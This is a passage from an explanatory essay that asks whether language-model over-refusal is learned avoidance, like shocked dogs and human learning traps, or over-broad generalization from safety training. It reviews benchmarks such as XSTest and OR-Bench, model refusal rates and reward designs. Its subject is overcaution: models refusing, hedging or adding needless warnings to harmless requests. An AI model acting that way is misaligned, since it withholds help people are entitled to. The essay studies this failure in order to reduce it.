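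The update formula explains the difference. With the bad start, the policy's average reward is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best an advantage of 0.751. But the second-best action is five times as likely, so its preference rises more than four times as fast. It soon dominates and raises the average reward toward 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and is even less likely to be chosen than at the start. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this the "gravity well."

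Delays can compound when an action pays off only several steps later. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem in which an agent moves through a chain of states. The agent's preference for the best action in one state keeps falling until it has learned to act well in the states that determine that action's payoff. Because learning in each state depends on first learning in others, the total learning time can grow exponentially.

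Some methods, such as natural policy gradient, rescale the updates so that learning slows down less for rare actions. They learn faster with exact updates, but *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that they can fail permanently when the agent learns from its own samples. If the agent samples a worse action enough times in a row, that action's probability can get so close to 1 that the agent never samples the others again.

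Whether an agent gets stuck on the worse action forever depends on how quickly it commits to that action. If it keeps choosing the worse action, and its chance of trying anything else on step *t* is 1/*t*, the probability that it never tries anything else is zero. If that chance is 1/*t*² from the second step on, the probability is 50 percent. Plain softmax gradient commits at the slower rate, so it doesn't get stuck forever, although a training run may end long before it recovers.

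These proofs mostly concern agents that store a separate preference for every action in every state. A neural network can do better or worse, because learning in one state also changes how it behaves in others.

### Learning from old data

Once an on-policy agent stops choosing an action, it gets no new experience of that action. Off-policy agents can store past experience and train on it repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. A single good result from a rarely chosen action can then raise the agent's estimate of that action's value in many separate updates.

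Replay has a drawback when an action stops being penalized. If the memory is full of results from when the action brought a penalty, the agent keeps relearning the penalty. If the agent has not tried the action since, the memory contains no evidence of the change.

Records from a different policy can supply data on an action the agent now rarely takes. A policy-gradient agent usually weights each record by the action's probability under its current policy, divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy chose the action half the time and the current one chooses it one time in 10,000, each record gets a weight of 0.0002. The agent then has a much more reliable measure of the action's reward, but the expected update is still multiplied by 0.0001. Old data therefore helps most when the agent uses it to correct stored values, which do not depend on how likely the action is.

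### Making an agent explore, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to have the agent act at random on a small share of its steps, but it then keeps incurring penalties for actions that really are bad. Occasional random actions are also unlikely to uncover anything that requires several unusual choices in a row. In the six-state model of the warning period, an agent that prefers to jump but picks at random on one step in ten waits about one time in 20. It therefore waits through all six states on about one trial in 64 million. It waits through only part of the period far more often, which is why avoidance in that model fades from the early states onward.

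Another remedy is to start every estimate higher than any possible reward. Each action the agent tries then yields less than its estimate, so the agent moves on to the other actions and comes back later. One unlucky draw no longer stops it from trying an action again. But the high starting estimates encourage exploration only once, early in learning. If Solomon and Wynne's dogs had started this way, the shocks in training would have lowered those estimates before the experimenters turned off the current.

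An entropy bonus gives the agent extra reward for spreading out its choices. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes learning much faster, with the distance from the optimum shrinking exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/*t*. But the bonus also changes the optimum. If three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 makes it optimal to choose the second-best action 27 percent of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bonus after a while or gradually shrinking it. They also note that it encourages variety regardless of how uncertain the agent is about each action, so it rewards trying a thoroughly tested bad action as much as an equally unlikely one that the agent has hardly tried.

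Entropy bonuses are better at preventing an action's probability from collapsing than at restoring it afterward, because the update is still multiplied by that probability. In the two-action example, with a bonus weight of 0.1, an action whose probability has fallen to 0.0001 recovers in about 28,000 steps, a little over half the time it takes without the bonus. A weight of 0.2 while the action still brought a penalty of 1 would have kept its probability above 0.006, and recovery from there takes hundreds of steps.

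A trainer can also force the agent to take the neglected action, much as response prevention makes an animal stay in the situation it avoids. If the training program treats each forced try as the agent's own choice, about 60 tries raise the action's probability from 0.0001 to one half. The trainer must know which action to force, and if the penalty is still in place, each forced try incurs it. When several actions are better than average, the one the trainer forces most often gains the most probability, whether or not it is the best.

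The updates proposed in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem* avoid the gravity well by giving the largest push to the action with the highest estimated value, however rare that action is. They work only if the estimate is right, so an agent that has tried an action twice and had bad luck both times will still pass it over.

How much an agent should explore depends on how long it will be able to use what it learns. Rich and Gureckis (2014) analyze this choice for people in *The value of approaching bad things*. As a simple illustration, suppose something has a 10 percent chance of being good. If it is good, every try gives a reward of 1, and if it is bad, every try gives a penalty of 1. The first try loses 0.8 on average. But if the thing turns out to be good, every later try gains 1, so trying it is worthwhile for anyone who expects to meet it more than nine times.

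### Learning traps in people

The psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. Their 2015 paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describes an experiment in which 101 volunteers played beekeepers. On each of 64 trials they saw a cartoon bee and decided whether to harvest its hive. Harvesting earned them 2 cents if the bee was friendly and cost them 10 if it was dangerous. The bees varied in their legs, bodies, wings and antennae, and the quarter that had a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body, were dangerous. Half of the volunteers learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they harvested, while the others found out either way.

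In a later test without feedback, volunteers who had always found out whether a hive was dangerous chose correctly on 81.5 percent of trials, compared with 71.5 percent for the others. The others more often followed a rule based on one feature, such as avoiding all six-legged bees. They also estimated that 36 percent of hives were dangerous, while the fully informed volunteers estimated 28 percent. The true figure was 25 percent. But the groups did not differ significantly in points earned, partly because a few of the fully informed volunteers harvested almost every hive.

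Avoiding six-legged bees is sensible for someone who notices only legs, because half of those bees are dangerous and harvesting them loses 4 cents on average. The mistake is missing the second feature, and avoiding these bees keeps people from finding the friendly ones that would reveal it. Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The simulated learner fell into the trap when it saw only the results of its own harvests, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. The trap was therefore caused by which bees the learner got feedback on, not by how many.

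A trap involving a single option with random payoffs, which is closer to Denrell's example, has been harder to produce, and Rich and Gureckis call it surprisingly difficult to demonstrate in the laboratory. One reason may be that people explore on purpose. Early in the bee game, the volunteers who had to harvest to get information harvested more than the others did.

The trap with two features seems more robust. In *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people kept falling into it despite several interventions that should have helped. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) report in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* that fewer than a quarter of those who had to approach a bee to learn about it found the full rule. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 215 people and added a version in which most bees were dangerous. People in that version were much more likely to find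 the full rule, which the researchers attribute to the extra attention that losses attract.

Denrell's asymmetry offers a simpler explanation. When most bees are friendly, a person using a one-feature rule avoids bees they should approach and never discovers the mistake. When most are dangerous, the same kind of rule leads them to approach bees they should avoid, and they learn of each mistake by being stung.

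Avoiding losses may preserve false beliefs better than seeking gains does. In each of two experiments in *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), about 300 people drew balls from two bags with identical contents. A rigged introduction made one bag look better, and people then made 84 free choices. In one experiment, a good draw earned points and a bad one earned nothing. In the other, a good draw lost nothing and a bad one lost points.

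By the end, only one group still falsely believed that the bags differed: the people who were avoiding losses and whose draws succeeded three times in four. Those who lost on most draws gave up the belief, perhaps because people have a reason to try the other bag when one usually fails. This matches the finding that people abandon an unreliable avoidance response sooner than a reliable one. But the remaining bias was only 7 percentage points, compared with 4 in the matching group that was seeking gains, which is weak evidence for a difference between gains and losses. Choices in every group had also drifted back to about even by the last trial, including in the group that still held the false belief.

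Children fall into these traps less often than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, gave a similar game to adults and to children aged four to seven. The children, like the adults, expected an uncertain choice to lead to a loss, but they were more willing to make it anyway, and they learned the true rule better. Each group learned like the other when given the kind of evidence the other had gathered. But exploration also made the children less efficient than adults at collecting rewards, even after they had learned the rule.

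Seeing someone else do better helps less than one might expect. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which people who had already fallen into a learning trap watched a partner who followed the best rule. A substantial number escaped, but most kept avoiding things they had just seen their partner approach and profit from.

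## The case that over-refusal is learned avoidance

The volunteers in the learning-trap experiments kept avoiding harmless bees because they had stopped collecting evidence about them. A language model that refuses harmless requests may be in a similar position. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal, in which a model declines to give a helpful response even though a safe one is possible. For example, a model might refuse to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for.

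Overcaution also has milder forms. A model may answer but add unnecessary warnings, hedge until the answer is useless, or send someone to a professional with a question it could have answered itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks what it calls "wet blanket" responses in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model.

### How researchers measure it

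*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 harmful questions, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partially refused another 22 percent. In one partial refusal, it declined to help a user kill time at an airport, then suggested ways to pass the time there.

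Cui and colleagues produced such questions on a much larger scale. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each was really harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Because the hard set was chosen for those refusals, refusal rates on it are a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues also calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8 percent of those that passed the vote would still be harmful, so a refusal rate below 2 percent on this test could consist partly of correct refusals.

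Refusal rates also depend on how researchers count partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts at several levels of risk. The models refused 30 percent of the time, or 47 percent if partial answers and failures to respond count as refusals. Three models refused more than half of the lowest-risk prompts, which the researchers wrote as legitimate research requests. Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1 percent of prompts at every level.

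### Rates in 2026

On broader tests, the newest models rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often its models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The test covers 16 subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran it both without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and with the one used on claude.ai.

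| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions also raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.7 to 99.5 percent. Results on specialized tests can be worse than the overall figures. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

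OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats, and that it handled harmful requests more safely.

Over-refusal varies much more among older models that anyone can download. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 of them on several tests and found over-refusal rates on OR-Bench from almost zero to 41 percent.

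| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got unsafe help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance and concluded that they are separate failures. But their result depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that does badly on both. Without it, the correlation in their data is about −0.4, so models that refuse more harmless requests tend to help with fewer harmful ones. Cui and colleagues had found a much stronger link across 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. In many models, safety does seem to come with over-refusal, but Qwen 2.5 7B shows that a model can be safe without it.

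### How refusal could become avoidance

Suppose a grader gives a model 1 point for a helpful answer to a harmless request, takes away 4 points for helping with a harmful one, and gives 0 for a refusal. Early in training, the model gets many questions about household poisons. A quarter of them are harmful, and it can't yet tell which. Answering all of them earns an average of 0.75 − 1, or −0.25 points per question. Refusing earns 0, which is the best the model can do at this stage, so training makes refusals more likely.

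Later the model gets better at telling the two kinds of question apart, perhaps through unrelated training. If it answered only the harmless ones, it would now earn 0.75 points per question instead of 0. But by then it refuses nearly every question that mentions poison, so the grader rarely has a helpful answer to reward.

In this account, a request that looks risky is the warning signal, the low score is the shock, and refusing is the jump. Like the dog in the lit compartment, a model that refuses gets the same result whether or not answering would still be penalized. Refusing is also partly passive avoidance, since the model withholds the kind of answer that once brought low scores. The account requires only that the policy has stopped receiving corrections, as in the actor-critic explanation of the dogs.

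Even a grader that penalizes needless refusals may not correct this, because many training methods score each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same request. If every answer is a refusal, they all get the same low score and none stands out as better.

In some over-refusals, the model recognizes the context that makes a request harmless but refuses anyway. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTest questions that placed violent or criminal words in a safe setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues note that it mostly recognized the setting. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't help anyone harm people in a video game or in real life.

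Refusals also cluster around dangerous subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a 2025 Claude model, reports that the model refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests, mainly ones about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Penalties for harmful answers are probably heaviest on these subjects, which would fit learned avoidance. But a model would show the same clustering if it had learned too broad an idea of what counts as harmful, for example by reacting to particular words.

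Needless caveats may work like the safety behaviors of anxious patients. If a model always attaches a warning to its medical answers and they score well, training never compares them with the same answers without the warning. Even if the grader took off points for the warning, the model would have to sample an answer without one before training could reward leaving it out.

Avoidance can't explain every refusal. If the model still can't tell the harmless poison questions from the harmful ones, refusing them all remains its best policy, and the problem is its judgment or the size of the penalty. Other refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that companies run to block risky exchanges. Anthropic says its classifiers for Fable 5.1 block searches for security flaws in compiled programs, although some people have innocent reasons for such searches. It chose a wider safety margin because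 the model is better at hacking.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is a more general version of this argument. AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed it in 2022 to explain how people come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner worked, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have built and that particular situations activate. If a friend smiles at your joke, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you to tell it, and they will come up again on similar occasions.

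On this view, a learner's values depend on which rewards it has received. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Some algorithms keep working out the consequences of every possible action, so they would eventually send the learner to fetch it. A person who never tries the drug never gets the reward, and so never develops the craving. Turner found this reassuring because he was arguing that a trained agent needn't end up seeking reward for its own sake. Over-refusal would be an unwelcome result of the same fact, because a model also doesn't learn from good answers it never gives.

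Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't always true of policy-gradient methods. In his revised wording, reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction doesn't undermine the reading of over-refusal as learned avoidance, which requires only an action, a situation and a score.

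Applying shard theory to chatbots takes some care because a person can stay away from a place where something bad once happened, but a model in training gets its requests from a fixed collection and can't choose them. It keeps getting the questions about poison, as the dogs kept encountering the darkness, and avoids only the helpful answer.

### Turner's argument that prohibitions are weak

Turner has also argued that learned prohibitions are fragile, which seems to count against the avoidance reading. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, he compares a baby that likes juice with an AI trained not to kill people. The baby first learns to drink juice in front of it, then to turn toward juice nearby, then to go and find some. Each step brings more juice and more reward, and the habit grows into planning. A rule against killing can't build on itself like this.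 Avoiding a penalty may strengthen the rule a little, but Turner expects it to stay simple, and the agent may find ways around it while pursuing other goals. He therefore recommends training an AI to want to protect people.

One commenter on the essay attributed the difference to how much the learner's choices affect the outcome. Whether the learner goes toward the juice changes its reward, so it has something to learn. An agent that stays far away from killing anyone gets the same result whatever else it does. The commenter added that a positive habit would also stop developing if the reward always came, as it would for someone who carried a juice dispenser everywhere.

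This explanation suggests that a prohibition can be both simple and long-lasting. If nothing the learner does changes the outcome, the rule is neither reinforced nor corrected. In the worked example, the dog's preference for jumping likewise stopped growing and never shrank. But Turner's warning about other goals still applies, because training also rewards a model for being helpful, and that could wear down a refusal habit.

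### Why persistence in use proves nothing

A dog that keeps avoiding a shock could stay put and learn that the shock is gone. A deployed model usually can't learn this way, because the company has stopped adjusting its weights, the numbers that training sets. If a chatbot refuses the same harmless question for a year, that shows only that nobody has changed it. So the comparison with avoidance has to be about what happens when training continues.

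Refusal rates can also change a lot without any learning. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, the share of harmless questions it fully refused fell from 38 to 14 percent. When they added a cautious system prompt to a Mistral model, its rate rose from 0.8 to 9.6 percent. Users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal by explaining what they want, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

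Comparing successive versions of a model is not much better. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal tendencies were fairly stable within model families, but that could mean either that an old habit survived or that the company trained the same tendency into each new model. Their Llama figures are also uneven, with over-refusal on OR-Bench going from 10.4 percent in the small version of Llama 2 to 11.1 in Llama 3 and 3.7 in Llama 3.1.

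### What the avoidance reading predicts

The most direct test would copy the dog experiments. Researchers would take two identical models and train one with heavy penalties for harmful answers. Then they would train both on harmless requests, using the same grader to reward helpful answers. If refusal is learned avoidance, the penalized model should keep refusing long after the penalties end. If it quickly began answering as often as the other model, its refusals would not be self-sustaining.

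Before running that test, researchers should check that refusing is a mistake by the grader's own standard. They could make the model write helpful answers to the requests it refuses and have the grader score them. If over-refusal is learned avoidance, these answers should score higher than the refusals. If the refusals score higher, the model is doing what its training rewards, and the remedy is to change the grader.

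The more often a model refuses, the longer over-refusal should also take to unlearn. A model that refuses a request half the time already produces helpful answers that the grader can reward, so it should improve quickly. One that refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 rarely produces an answer to reward, so it should barely change for a long time.

Forcing helpful answers during training should work better than continuing to train without forcing them, just as response prevention works better than letting a dog keep jumping. Trainers could write the opening words of a helpful answer and let the model finish it, or include helpful answers written by someone else. If the model then produces such answers on its own often enough for the grader to reward them, it should keep improving after the forcing ends. Stopping too soon should bring the refusals back, as with the blocked dog in the worked example.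 Including a few helpful answers while the penalties are still in force should keep the habit from becoming as strong.

If prohibitions are as weak as Turner thinks, however, training a model to be helpful on unrelated tasks should reduce its refusals even if it never practices answering the requests it refuses. If that happened, a lack of helpful samples would matter much less than the avoidance reading implies.

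## The case that over-refusal is over-broad generalization

A model can refuse harmless requests without any history of avoidance. If the examples that teach it to refuse share words and phrasing with ordinary requests, it will learn to refuse some of the ordinary ones too. The fault then lies in the examples, the grader or the rule developers wanted the model to learn, rather than in the model's failure to try other answers.

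The best evidence for this view is that over-refusal appears in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. No grader scores the model's own answers, so it has no penalty to avoid. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones also rose above 20 percent.

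### How a refusal spreads

Lu and colleagues use an approximation to describe how a model's shared weights spread a refusal from one request to another:

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Let x be a harmful request in the training data and x′ some other request, and let K measure how much the two depend on the same weights. K was high between harmful requests and harmless requests that resembled them, and training hardly changed it, so the model became more likely to refuse both kinds. Partway through training, it had about a 10 percent chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

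The obvious remedy is to train on harmless look-alike requests with helpful answers, but models sometimes still refuse them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examine why in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Refusals are nearly identical, so the updates from harmful examples push the weights in nearly the same direction and add up. Helpful answers differ from one another, so their updates point in different directions. Suppose each of 200 harmful examples moves the model's response to a look-alike request 0.1 units toward refusal, and the request's own example moves it 5 units toward an answer. The net movement is 15 units toward refusal, even though every training example had the correct response.

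Chen and colleagues also plotted Llama 2's internal representations of requests. Harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them formed separate groups in the middle layers and overlapped more in later layers. This might explain why Llama 2 could recognize that a question was about a video game and still refuse it, although a two-dimensional plot shows only roughly what the network can distinguish.

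Their remedy removes the part of each look-alike's update that lies along the shared refusal direction, and trains the network to keep the two groups apart. Llama 2 originally answered 26 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 look-alikes with helpful answers, raised this to 66 percent, and the remedy raised it to 77 percent. The model was equally safe in all three cases on a test of harmful requests. Most of the gain therefore came from including correct examples, which suggests that their absence was the larger problem.

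### Refusal triggers

A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video." If the training data pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse those parts too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such cues refusal triggers.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request with only the harmful content removed. For example, a request asking how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one asking how to get documents out of a cabinet legally. They then gave the rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it didn't answer.

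Xue and colleagues tested the triggers on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refuses very little. It refused 4 percent of the triggers before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples carried 80 percent of the weight in training, it still refused 71 percent. It refused fewer triggers when GPT-4o had reworded them, and only 45 percent of the loosest rewordings.

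Developers usually try to prevent over-refusal by adding ordinary instructions to the training data, often from a public collection called Alpaca. But few of these resemble the harmful requests, so a model can fit all its examples by refusing anything that sounds like those requests. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 matched examples, which they made from the triggers and paired with helpful answers.

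| Test | Before safety training | With about 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Grade-school math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, SORRY-Bench | 86% | 1% | 8% |
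| Harmful requests that succeeded, JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, HEx-PHI | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The matched examples prevented much more over-refusal, though refusals on four of the five tests stayed well above their starting level and harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. The comparison probably exaggerates how badly generic data works. Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture and got far milder over-refusal, so a model that refuses 96 percent of math problems has had unusually harsh training. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot," so a useless answer to a harmful request counts as a successful attack.

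Another of their comparisons is more convincing. When they built the harmless examples from looser rewordings of the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21 percent to as much as 60 percent. The refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the responses. Llama 3.1 answered 39 percent of the harmless XSTest questions when trained on the usual responses, which give a stock refusal and then a reason, and 71 percent when trained on responses that gave only the reason. Without the stock refusal, it complied with harmful requests just as rarely on one test, but its compliance rose from 2 to 6 percent on another.

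Kim and Kim then put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason. The model answered only 44 percent of the XSTest questions, so a repeated opening can cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal.

They also added the stock refusal only to training requests that contained a particular word, such as "shoot." The model then answered 72 percent of harmless requests containing that word, such as questions about shooting photographs, compared with 88 to 90 percent when the refusals were added to requests containing other words. With 50 questions per word, the difference is about eight questions, and for "kill" it was only three. But the consequences of answering had not changed, so avoidance can't explain the difference.

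Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar pattern in ordinary models. Llama 3.1 refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama 3 refused to respond to a user who was proud to be Jewish. Training on hate speech probably links the names of the groups it targets with refusal.

### Graders that prefer refusals

Reinforcement learning can teach over-refusal directly if the grader scores refusals above helpful answers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when the people who rank a model's answers get vague instructions, they fall back on their own judgment, and the model can become too cautious or too judgmental.

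Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke the company's policy into statements a language model could check, such as whether an answer refuses the request or criticizes the user. They added a weighted sum of these checks to the ordinary reward. For a harmless request, the rules rank a refusal below any helpful answer. Their model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human rankings.

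The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a similar view of the chatbots that refused harmless questions containing words like "kill" in 2023. It attributes the refusals to the developers' guidelines for collecting data and the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities, rather than to what people called "too much RLHF."

Later automated graders have also had problems. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated responses to sensitive questions. They preferred partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the actionable details, to other forms of refusal. Six automated graders scored the same kinds of response and often ranked partial compliance lowest. But when a user gave an innocent reason for an innocent-looking question, the graders mostly preferred a full answer.

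Developers can also penalize refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for harmless prompts that averages a general helpfulness score with a refusal score from a judge. The refusal scale ranges from a direct answer to a response that blocks even safe related requests or scolds the user.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed the training target in a method it calls safe-completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then comply or refuse, so their responses depended too much on how the request was worded. For example, the o3 model gave full technical details when a user asked how to ignite a compound used in fireworks, but refused when the user asked for the same details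 more bluntly.

The new training judges the answer rather than the request. One grader scores how safe the answer is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. Operational instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and earn a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods, which the policy allows, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.6. The model can also earn reward by explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative.

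OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old version required the model to refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, advice for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model must judge whether its answer would make harm materially easier. It must still refuse when the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained to give safe completions. The second comparison is less controlled because those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, sorted into three groups: benign, malicious, and "dual-use" (prompts whose purpose was unclear).

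In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on the other prompts about the same. The researchers scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and only for safe answers. It rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds.

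When a model did give an unsafe answer, the answer was also usually less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 15 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43 percent of o3's. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| | Refusal training, controlled pair | Safe-completions, controlled pair | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
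|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Changing what training rewards therefore changes how models refuse. But the study is weaker evidence about why they refuse harmless requests, because helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where refusing had been the intended behavior, and only slightly on benign ones. The new method also changed both the example answers and the reward, so the controlled comparison can't show which change mattered.

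### Has the penalty ended?

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne turned off the shock, so their dogs' later jumps were unnecessary. In model training, the penalty often remains. Under OpenAI's old policy, refusing was the correct response to a request that merely resembled one for criminal advice. A model that refused a crime novelist was doing what its training rewarded, like a dog that keeps jumping because it would still get a shock if it stayed.

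Developers will always want to penalize harmful answers, so whether over-refusal is the model's mistake depends on whether training still penalizes answers to harmless requests. If it does, the model has correctly learned a poor target. If that penalty has ended, continued refusal is a mistake, but it can have more than one cause.

| State of training | Why the model keeps refusing | What should change it |
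|---|---|---|
| The grader scores a refusal above a helpful answer | Refusing earns more | A different grader or policy |
| No harmless look-alikes appear in training | Refusal spreads from harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
| Harmless look-alikes appear, and the grader prefers helpful answers, but the model always refuses | It gives no helpful answer for the grader to reward | Helpful answers that the trainers supply or force |

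Only the last row describes learned avoidance, in which the model's own refusals keep the evidence from appearing. The middle row also involves missing evidence, but there the trainers left out the requests.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Xue and colleagues' matched examples reduced refusals, but this does not distinguish over-broad generalization from avoidance, because both predict that supplying helpful answers will reduce refusals.

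They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces the answers itself. With generic examples, refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 17 to 98 percent, while the model kept answering math problems. With matched examples, refusals rose only to 57 percent, but 25 percent of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests succeeded, compared with 8 percent with generic examples. This doesn't test avoidance either, because the uncensored model answered nearly every trigger at first, which gave the grader plenty of helpful answers to reward.

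A better test would start with a model that already refuses the triggers. Researchers would add the triggers to reinforcement learning without supplying written answers, using a grader that prefers helpful ones. If the model refuses only because its earlier training lacked harmless look-alikes, refusals should fall soon after the triggers are added. If refusals sustain themselves, they should fall quickly for triggers the model sometimes answers and hardly at all for those it always refuses. Researchers would need to compare triggers that are equally similar to harmful requests, because the model probably refuses the most similar ones most often.

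The test modeled on the dog experiments, in which training continues without the penalties, could also separate the two views. In Chen and colleagues' account, harmful examples keep pushing the model to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, so these refusals should decline once trainers remove the examples. But they could also decline because the model forgot its safety training, so researchers would have to check that it still refused harmful requests.

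Both explanations can be true of the same model, because one may explain how refusals begin and the other why they last. Punished pigeons at first pecked less at colors near the punished one, but they kept pecking enough to learn which were safe. A model that refuses 71 percent of its triggers also gives enough helpful answers to learn from. But if a model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a trigger each time, and reinforcement learning samples eight responses to each of the 248 triggers, there is about an 82 percent chance that all 1,984 samples will be refusals. The model would then have no helpful answers to learn from, even though it learned to refuse by imitating examples and never received a penalty.

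## Whether on-policy training can correct over-refusal

If over-refusal is learned avoidance, ordinary reinforcement learning should have trouble correcting it on prompts the model almost always refuses, even when the grader prefers a helpful answer. Simple arithmetic supports this prediction, but the evidence from training runs is more mixed.

### How often a helpful answer turns up

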